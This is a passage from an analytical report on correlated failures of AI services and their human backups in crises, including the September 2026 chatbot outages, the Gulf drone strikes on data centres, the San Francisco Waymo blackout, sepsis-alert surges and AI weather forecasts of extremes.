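OpenAI kept its incident open for some time after the fix, and later recorded another period of errors. Some users also complained about Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge an outage, and its cloud status history showed none.

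Customers with two suppliers could lose both. Duke University's IT department reported the loss of OpenAI's services and Claude in a single notice, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). It did not confirm that OpenAI's services were back until the afternoon.

Many people suspected a fault at a cloud or network company, which was reasonable because failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in October 2025 had shown how such faults can spread to AI platforms. One theory was that the fault lay in a region of Microsoft's Azure cloud on the US east coast, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's status history. Neither Amazon nor Google reported cloud downtime. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro, "Our services are operating normally."

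A better lead for Claude and Grok is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX, whose AI business includes Grok. ITPro reported in May that Anthropic was renting all of the site's computing capacity. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and SpaceX apologised afterwards to its "impacted compute partners". But SpaceX did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. Anthropic also runs Claude on other companies' computers, so a fault in Memphis may not have caused all of Claude's problems that morning.

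The Memphis outage doesn't directly explain ChatGPT's failure, which began more than an hour later. Some users of the social network X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would be a cascade, as when a chatbot breaks and its customers overwhelm the call-centre staff. The order of events fits this explanation, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can happen without a rush of new users. For example, OpenAI (2026) said that a routing change on 14 July sent too many requests to too few machines and disrupted ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. In the days after 3 September, news organisations could not establish whether the three outages shared a cause.

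### How much overlap would chance produce?

The published availabilities give a simple test of independence. If two services fail independently, the time for which both are down should be the length of the period multiplied by each service's share of downtime. Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, so for ChatGPT and Claude:

129,600 × 0.0036 × 0.006 ≈ 2.8 minutes

On 3 September alone, problems at all three services overlapped for about 34 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error to its fix. That is 12 times the overlap expected over the whole 90 days. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) instead used the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which is 33 times the expected total.

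These ratios make the link look stronger than it is, because people only ran the test after something striking had happened. Overlap also varies widely from quarter to quarter around the average of 2.8 minutes. If ChatGPT's outages all lasted 30 minutes, Claude's all lasted an hour, and the two were independent, they would overlap in roughly one quarter out of seven, for about 20 minutes at a time. Anyone who watched several pairs of providers for a few years would probably see such an overlap.

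Another problem with the calculation is that its availability figures may discount partial outages, while the 34 and 93 minutes count them in full. In Chu and colleagues' data, undiscounted downtime was 1.9 times the discounted figure for ChatGPT and 3.1 times for Claude. Applying those ratios to the 2026 figures raises the expected overlap from 2.8 minutes to about 16.

The expected overlap also rises when outages cluster in shared working hours. If all outages fell between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays, which is 24% of the week, the expected overlap would be about four times as large. Combined with the adjustment for partial outages, that gives 68 minutes, which is between the two measures of the actual overlap. Real outages are more spread out, so 68 minutes is too high, but it does show that the overlap on the morning of 3 September could have happened without a shared fault.

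A second provider would have been worth having even in this quarter, which included the worst morning on record for such arrangements. Claude was down for about 778 minutes in the 90 days. If ChatGPT was unavailable for 34 of those minutes, it could have covered about 96% of Claude's downtime, and if it was unavailable for 93, it could have covered 88%. If the two services failed independently, the expected figure would be 99.6%. These figures are rough because they assume that the outages did not overlap on any other day, and they again compare full minutes with discounted ones.

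A second provider only helps if the customer can switch to it. Ticong points out that if software is written for one company's API, engineers must set up a way to switch in advance, and recommends testing it by removing the main model from a workflow. Notebookcheck suggests that customers run a smaller model on their own hardware. It would be less capable but would not depend on the provider or the internet. The human backup must take over any work these arrangements don't cover.

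### A cluster without a shared fault

Another group of outages two months later shows how easily separate failures can look like one event. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

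Anthropic's (2026) status log for that week records one failure caused by Microsoft's outage and another that apparently only coincided with it. The tools that let Claude read mail and calendars in Microsoft 365 returned errors for just over 24 hours on 12 and 13 November. During that time, Claude itself had trouble for about two and a half hours. Anthropic attributed the tool errors to Microsoft but gave no such explanation for the wider trouble. Someone who looked only at the times could easily have blamed Microsoft for both.

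Some of the November outages may also have had a weaker connection to each other. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software, and organisations are racing to patch those flaws before attackers can use them. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and several banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A cybersecurity specialist told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

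Hurried patching raises each organisation's chance of an outage, but each may break something different at a different time. This makes the rush an unusual common cause, unlike those in the beta-factor model, because it would crowd more outages into the same weeks without necessarily making any two coincide. It could still matter to a human backup, because the same rush can break both an AI service and the ordinary software that people need to do its work by hand. The rush does not explain the whole cluster, however, and the patching may slow down once organisations have fixed the existing flaws.

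### Ordinary causes on ordinary days

In the outage records, most failures with a known cause come from software changes, faults inside the service or growth in use. These can all happen without a crisis, which weakens the argument that AI tools fail when people need them most.

Two OpenAI incidents had typical internal causes. OpenAI (2026) traced about 30 minutes of errors on 4 March to an internal scheduler that ran a large batch of queued actions at once and temporarily reduced capacity. In the other incident, OpenAI found that a configuration update was incompatible with an internal service, which broke logins and other functions. Anthropic's log for 12 to 26 August lists incidents on 10 of the 15 days, which is too often for rare events to have caused most of them. Many entries give no cause, but none mentions an emergency outside the company.

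*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study from inside Microsoft, supports the same view. It classified 156 serious incidents that affected the company's AI models between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, often as timeouts, and about 20% in the underlying infrastructure. Around 96% affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. The study excluded incidents in the two most severe grades on Microsoft's scale, so it may have missed rare failures that take down many models together.

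The weekly pattern that Chu and colleagues found also fits ordinary causes. Engineers and customers are busiest on weekdays, whereas storms and epidemics don't depend on the day of the week.

All this is good evidence that crises do not cause most outages, but it is weaker evidence about how reliable AI services are during a crisis. Suppose that crises fill 1% of the time and a service is five times as likely to be down during a crisis as on an ordinary day. About 95% of its downtime would still fall on ordinary days, because there are so many more of them. A long list of ordinary outages would therefore be expected whether or not outages are more likely during crises.

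Telling the difference would require comparing outage rates during crises with those at other times, which neither Chu and colleagues nor Ranganathan and colleagues did. Causes are often hard to establish anyway, because only about 6% of the incident reports in Chu and colleagues' data came with a later analysis of what went wrong.

If growth in use can overload an AI service, a sudden rush of users during a crisis could overload it too, even if no war or blackout damages its data centres.

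## Crises that stop the AI and overload its human helpers

A flood that cuts a hospital's power can stop both the AI that reads its scans and the screens its radiologists would use to read them instead. This is a shared physical cause, in which the crisis damages power, networks or data centres that both the AI and the people need. In a demand surge, everything they need keeps working, but so many machines or customers need help at once that the people fall behind. How far they fall behind depends on their surge capacity, which is the extra work the available people can take on when demand jumps.

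AI outages and overloaded human helpers need different remedies. Moving a computer to another city protects it from a local blackout but doesn't shorten the queue for human help, and extra staff are no use if they can't log in. But one crisis can cause both problems, and it isn't always clear afterwards which did the damage.

### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, what Amazon first called "objects" hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing "sparks and fire". 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported this description alongside news of Iranian attacks on the country. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, later said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon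 Web Services* (2026), another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the firefighting did further harm.

AWS groups its data centres into availability zones, which are physically separate so that one can take over if a fire or power cut disables another. The UAE has three. AWS's status page described two of them as "significantly impaired", according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The third kept running, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the damaged zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once broke customers' standard recovery plans. In common-cause failure terms, the coupling factor was location, because the two zones were close enough for one attack to reach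 both.

About 60 AWS services were down in the region on the first day, and Cyber Security News later counted 109 disrupted services in *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. People had trouble with banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. Services were still disrupted on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

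Most of this was ordinary software, not AI. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Human backups need ordinary software too. A bank clerk who takes over from a chatbot has to see the customer's account. If the chatbot and the account records run in the same data centre, one drone can disable both, and the clerk can then do little for the customer.

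Counts of failed services don't measure how well people coped. That would require knowing how many payments bank staff processed by hand, or how many stranded customers found a taxi on the street. Some businesses may have managed quite well. The strikes are therefore good evidence that a crisis can disable AI tools and people's software together, but they don't show how often the people then failed.

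### What distance and backup power can do

Organisations can pay to remove much of this physical link. TeleGeography notes that AWS leaves customers to arrange backups outside the region. A bank with a working copy of its systems in Europe could have switched to that copy. Many customers apparently had no such copy ready, since thousands spent days moving their work elsewhere.

A smaller AI model on a hospital's own machines would keep working if a distant data centre failed, but a flood at the hospital could stop the model and the radiologists at once. A hospital that wants protection from both distant and local failures needs a local model and a remote one.

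Backup power protects equipment from the most common physical threat, a failure of the electricity grid, but not from every threat. In the UAE, firefighters shut off both the main supply and the generators at the first data centre while they fought the fire.

Companies can also spread out their human helpers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has about half of its remote assistance staff in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some San Francisco politicians dislike relying on people so far away in an emergency, but a blackout in the city doesn't cut power to staff in the Philippines. Waymo's cars still blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout, even though its remote staff were well outside the affected area.

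### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A self-driving Waymo car normally treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The assistant is the car's human backup for that one decision, and can advise the car but not steer it. If the car can't continue even with this advice, somebody has to go and move it.

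The main events of the day appear below. The times come from CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions*, what Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed in the same case.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused it, and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
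| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
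| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars peak |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service in most of the city |

The reports peaked after the suspension, probably because a suspension prevents new trips but does not free a car that is already stuck.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during which they appeared to need outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

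Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the same blackout. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a valid failure rate, because some of the stops happened in traffic jams away from any dark signal, and a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes before it got its answer may still count as a successful crossing.

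The overload affected Waymo's hotline for first responders as well as its remote assistants. City dispatchers had to call the hotline when they wanted a stalled car moved. They made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed during an emergency six months earlier, when five calls produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

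When Waymo was slow to move its cars, the work fell to its last human backup, firefighters and other city staff, who were already busy because of the same blackout. The city received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

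The extent of the harm the cars did is less clear. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks it missed many others because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. But most of the extra 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, and the city concedes it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

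### Why the cars stopped

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo told the city hearing that it wanted to let passengers finish their trips, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

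The 7,000 crossings support Koopman's view because they show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But operations and software are not clearly separate here, because the software determined how often a car requested confirmation. Waymo says it adopted its cautious rules for these requests when it had fewer cars. The rules had worked in smaller outages, but a rule that is sensible for one car can be a bad one when 800 cars meet dark signals on the same evening.

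Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. Carroll said the problems started almost immediately. The blocked fire crew at 2:20 p.m. supports her account, but a single blocked crew doesn't prove that there was already a backlog.

Another possible explanation is that the cars lost contact with their helpers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised the same possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* but labelled it speculation. Smith also wondered whether the cars had rejected the assistants' advice, or whether Waymo had managed its queue badly. The order in which the assistants dealt with the stalled cars would have mattered because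 some were blocking others.

If mobile network failures caused the delays, the blackout was partly a case of shared physical cause. Waymo told the regulator that the backlog caused the delays, and did not mention mobile networks. Its account is self-interested but plausible, because the assistants could hardly have received an unusual number of requests if the cars had been cut off. Coverage could still have been patchy in some streets. The late start of the backlog doesn't rule out network failures either, since batteries at mobile masts can run down after a few hours. A surge in demand probably caused most of the delays, and lost connections may have added to them.

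### How a queue gets out of hand

A surge can quickly overwhelm a team that seems to have plenty of staff. Suppose 600 robotaxis each need one minute of help every two hours. Together they make 300 requests an hour, which keeps 5 of the company's 12 on-duty operators busy.

Then the signals go dark, and each car needs help ten times as often. The cars now send 3,000 requests an hour, which would take 50 operators to answer. The 12 on duty can answer 720, so the queue grows by 2,280 requests an hour.

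The queue soon grows more slowly, because waiting cars make no new requests. Each moving car now makes 5 requests an hour, so the 12 operators, who can handle 720 requests an hour, can keep up with only 144 moving cars. After 12 minutes, about 290 cars are stationary. The number levels off at 456, and by then a typical car drives for 12 minutes and then stands still for 38.

The same calculation for smaller surges gives:

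| Requests per car | Operators needed to keep all cars moving | Cars stationary with 12 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 5 |
| Double | 10 | About 10 |
| Three times normal | 15 | 120 |
| Five times normal | 25 | 312 |
| Ten times normal | 50 | 456 |

The team copes well until demand reaches 2.4 times its normal level, and then it fails abruptly. A drill with twice the usual number of requests would have gone smoothly, so the company would have learned very little from it about a blackout. The operators in the example answer every request correctly, but most of their answers come too late, which is a failure when a car is in the middle of a junction.

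The company could keep 50 operators on duty, but most of them would be idle on ordinary days. It could change the software so that a blackout only doubles the requests, which its 12 operators could handle. Or it could take most of its cars off the road, leaving no more than 144. It would have to do this early, because a stationary car waiting for help can't drive itself back to the depot. That supports Koopman's complaint about the timing.

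The example's request rates are invented, but its staffing is close to Waymo's. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company said that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 50 in the example.

Waymo's agents also serve several cities, an advantage that the example leaves out. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), so roughly a third of them entered the affected area. If a third of a fleet needs ten times as much help and the rest needs the usual amount, total demand rises only fourfold. Sharing staff this way works as long as demand in the other cities stays normal.

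### What changed afterwards

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so the cars there have more context and need confirmation less often. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, to help it react sooner. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved training for its hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

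When traffic signals lose power, having the cars make fewer requests for help is probably a better remedy than adding staff, given the arithmetic above. But a crisis that confuses the cars in some new way could produce the same queue of requests, and then only spare staff or a smaller fleet would help. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

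California has taken some steps in this direction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials electronically order driverless cars out of an area. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*. The 30-second rule in effect requires companies to have surge capacity on their hotlines, but answering a call does not guarantee that the car gets moved. The California Public Utilities Commission had asked Waymo detailed questions about the blackout, but its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, deals with matters such as permits, exemptions and airports.

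Three days after the emergency rules took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, and the traffic afterwards stranded dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor then wrote to the state asking for tougher standards. His letter cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If those reports are right, even people standing next to a car could not always take over. These accounts don't show that remote assistants had another backlog, though, and cars blocked by traffic don't need their advice.

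On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area, and several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo acted earlier. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. Fewer cars on the road should mean fewer cars in need of help. However, a forecast storm is an easier test than a sudden blackout, and neither event tested the changes Waymo had made for dark signals.

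Withdrawing the cars also causes problems, because other forms of transport must then carry everyone. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that a city still has to get an emergency room technician to the hospital. As long as robotaxis carry a small share of passengers, taxis, buses and private cars can probably carry those passengers instead. That will become harder if people come to depend on robotaxis and fewer human drivers are available.

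### Crises that affect only one side

Some crises overload people without affecting the AI. The Oslo attacks of 2011 filled a trauma centre with patients while its computers kept working. On such a night at a hospital that uses AI to read scans, the software could process the extra scans if it had enough computing capacity. The radiologists would not have to replace it, but they would still have to check its work, which could become a bottleneck. The AI might also fail that night for some ordinary reason, but this would be no more likely than on any other night. The AI's failure and the radiologists' overload would therefore not be linked, although the crisis would increase the harm from having both at once.

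An epidemic among staff can greatly weaken the human backup without affecting the AI. If it keeps half the radiologists at home, the AI reader is no more likely to break down, and it can even serve as a backup for the people. The hospital can then estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their overall failure rates, provided that the radiologists' rate includes their performance during epidemics. All this assumes that the epidemic doesn't also fill the hospital with scans that the AI reads badly.

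The separation disappears if the AI needs people on ordinary days. Suppose illness leaves the invented robotaxi company with 4 operators instead of 12. They can answer 240 requests an hour, but the 600 cars make 300 even in normal traffic. About 120 cars would end up stationary, as many as in the threefold surge, although nothing is wrong with the software or the streets. The company could avoid this by running only 480 cars until its operators recovered. Having operators work at several sites would also reduce the risk, since a local outbreak would then be unlikely to make 8 of the 12 ill at once.

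## AI errors in conditions unlike the training data

A crisis can also make an AI tool give wrong answers while its power, network and data centre all keep working. The most likely cause is distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes new cases differ from those in the training data. The patterns a model learned from past cases may not hold for a new disease or for a heatwave hotter than any on record. Most models still return an answer, often with as much apparent confidence as before, so users get no warning of the error.

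Not every crisis presents an AI tool with cases unlike its training data. Hurricanes do enormous damage, for example, but weather archives contain many of them.

### A risk score that stays online

Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that scores each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse and flags those with high scores to a nurse. The tool relies mainly on temperature and heart rate, which were good warning signs in its training data. Then an epidemic brings in, say, 500 extra patients in a week. The disease lowers the oxygen in their blood but has little effect on temperature or heart rate, so the tool flags, say, a tenth of them more or less at random.

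| | Ordinary week | Epidemic week |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Alerts | 100 | 150 |
| Patients who get worse | 40 | 140 |
| Of these, patients the tool flagged | 30 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 27% |
| Share of worsening patients flagged | 75% | 29% |

The tool scores every patient on time and still flags 10% of them. Nurses who respond to the alerts find that 27% are correct, which is hard to tell apart from the usual 30%. But the tool now misses 100 patients who get worse, compared with 10 in an ordinary week. The hospital can discover this only by following up the patients who did not trigger an alert.

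Shelby likens this kind of failure to what engineers call grey failure, in which a component is neither fully working nor fully broken. The paper recommends monitoring a model's inputs and its calibration, meaning whether events the model gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Firms should also decide in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure. In the example, monitoring the inputs would give the earliest warning, but only if the hospital tracked oxygen levels, which the tool hardly uses.

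If AI tools did become less reliable in crises, good average performance could hide large losses. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) simulates an organisation of 200 employees who rely on AI. In 8% of quarters, a shock strikes just as the range of tasks the AI can handle shrinks. Adopting AI without safeguards cuts average errors by 38% but raises the worst quarterly losses by 56%. The simulation assumes the link between crises and AI errors, so it isn't evidence that the link exists.

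### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to spot sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data on the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

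| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Two weeks later, the hospitals were getting 1,504 alerts a day.

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equalled only 14% of the number of remaining patients. The rest of the rise must have come from new patients or from changes in the condition of those already there.

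The extra alerts may well have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study is good evidence that a crisis can quickly change how an AI tool behaves, but not that the tool became less accurate. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched, and that hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit a viral disease.

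The flood of alerts also made the failure visible. Michigan responded by turning the model off, which left its nurses to watch for sepsis without it during the first wave.

### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasters can test the accuracy of AI models more directly because they can soon check each forecast against the actual weather. They can also compare AI models with physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations and so depend less on past examples.

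*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which were trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. The study identified every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a given place broke the record for that calendar month in the training data. There were about 249,000 such cases in 2020 alone, although one heatwave could account for many of them by breaking records at neighbouring places.

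Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all of them at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. Someone relying on such a model would see a forecast of an ordinary hot day just before an unprecedented one.

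Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this result comes from an unfair comparison. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, which they do best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If 30°C and a record 40°C are equally likely, such a model should forecast 35°C, so it will never forecast the record. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can reach 40°C.

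Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing dozens of forecasts, which show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two such models from Google DeepMind with ECMWF's physics-based equivalent on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than all of the physics-based forecasts, compared with between 9% and 21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based system's figure to a similar level, but the AI models still gave better probabilities for extreme heat.

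These results depend partly on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF has two widely used reconstructions of the weather, ERA5 and the starting conditions for HRES. They contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022, but only 317,000 in common. The AI models clearly beat the physics-based ones when checked against the HRES data, but the results are mixed with ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models did better there too. Even so, 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based forecasts. Some of those misses are unavoidable, because a forecast for a large grid square can't capture every local hot spot.

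Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one kind of weather, and they do not rule out that AI models have trouble going beyond their training data. But they show that such trouble need not make an AI model worse than the alternative. Their criticism of Zhang and colleagues is less reassuring for anyone who still uses a single-forecast model. That such a model understates extremes may be a natural result of its training, but if a city opens too few cooling centres because of it, that is still a silent failure. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing the newer kind of model too.

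### Hurricanes and the value of AI in a crisis

AI models have done very well at forecasting hurricanes, the kind of event where a bad forecast does the most harm. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in forecasts up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well. It had also beaten the official track forecasts at most forecast lengths in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

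The model also did well on Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Florida Panhandle in October. Conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, but *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the right part of the coast from the start. It is the same model that forecasts everyday weather, not one built specially for hurricanes, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

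*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence, comparing DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based system on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. The AI model forecast the location more accurately for about 90% of them. Its advantage across several weather variables was larger around cyclones than over the world as a whole, the opposite of what would be expected if AI tools did worse in crises. The test included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it did not measure how often the model forecasts storms that never form.

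The AI models did worse on peak winds, which they tended to underestimate. This may reflect an error in their training data more than distribution shift, since Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5, on which the models were trained, also makes cyclone winds too weak. Developers can sometimes correct such an error easily. According to Local 10, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple historical average until its developers added a small correction in August 2026. In tests on storms from 2025, the correction cut the error by two-thirds. It does not yet apply to the sets of forecasts that professional forecasters prefer.

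### What separates the good cases from the bad

How accurately an AI model forecasts an event seems to depend heavily on whether its training data contain similar events. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all Category 3 to 5 storms from a model's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. The model could not forecast them accurately, but it showed promise when the training data included strong storms from a different region.

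The same distinction may explain why GraphCast did well at predicting Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented in the area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, analysed forecasts of the storm by GraphCast and two other AI models. Translocation means applying what a model has learned from events in one place to another place, while extrapolation means forecasting something stronger than any example in the training data, from any place. An event that is new to a city can therefore still resemble events elsewhere in the training data.

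AI models can do poorly on common kinds of storms that behave in rare ways. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that, for typhoons from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly. Newer models may have improved. The hurricane center's operations chief told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that AI models now appear to be good at quickly predicting changes in the winds that steer a storm.

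Weather may also be an unusually favourable field for AI. The same physical laws apply in Dubai as everywhere else, so experience from other regions carries over. By contrast, a new disease can change what a symptom means, and customers in a market panic may behave differently than in any earlier year. The hurricane results may therefore be less reassuring for organisations in fields such as medicine and finance.

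### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A second AI model might compensate for the first's errors when conditions differ from the training data, if the two have different weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models in pairs on a set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

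Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. But Kim and colleagues also found that models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, and that more accurate models did so even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A customer who bought both as a precaution might have had almost no protection against wrong answers.

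Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for the models' accuracy. It builds on an older one, error consistency, which starts from the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If the actual total is 91%, error consistency is:

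(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The second model then fails on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong, although it fails on only 10% overall. For two equally accurate models, error consistency has exactly the same role as the weight on certain failure in the THERP formula.

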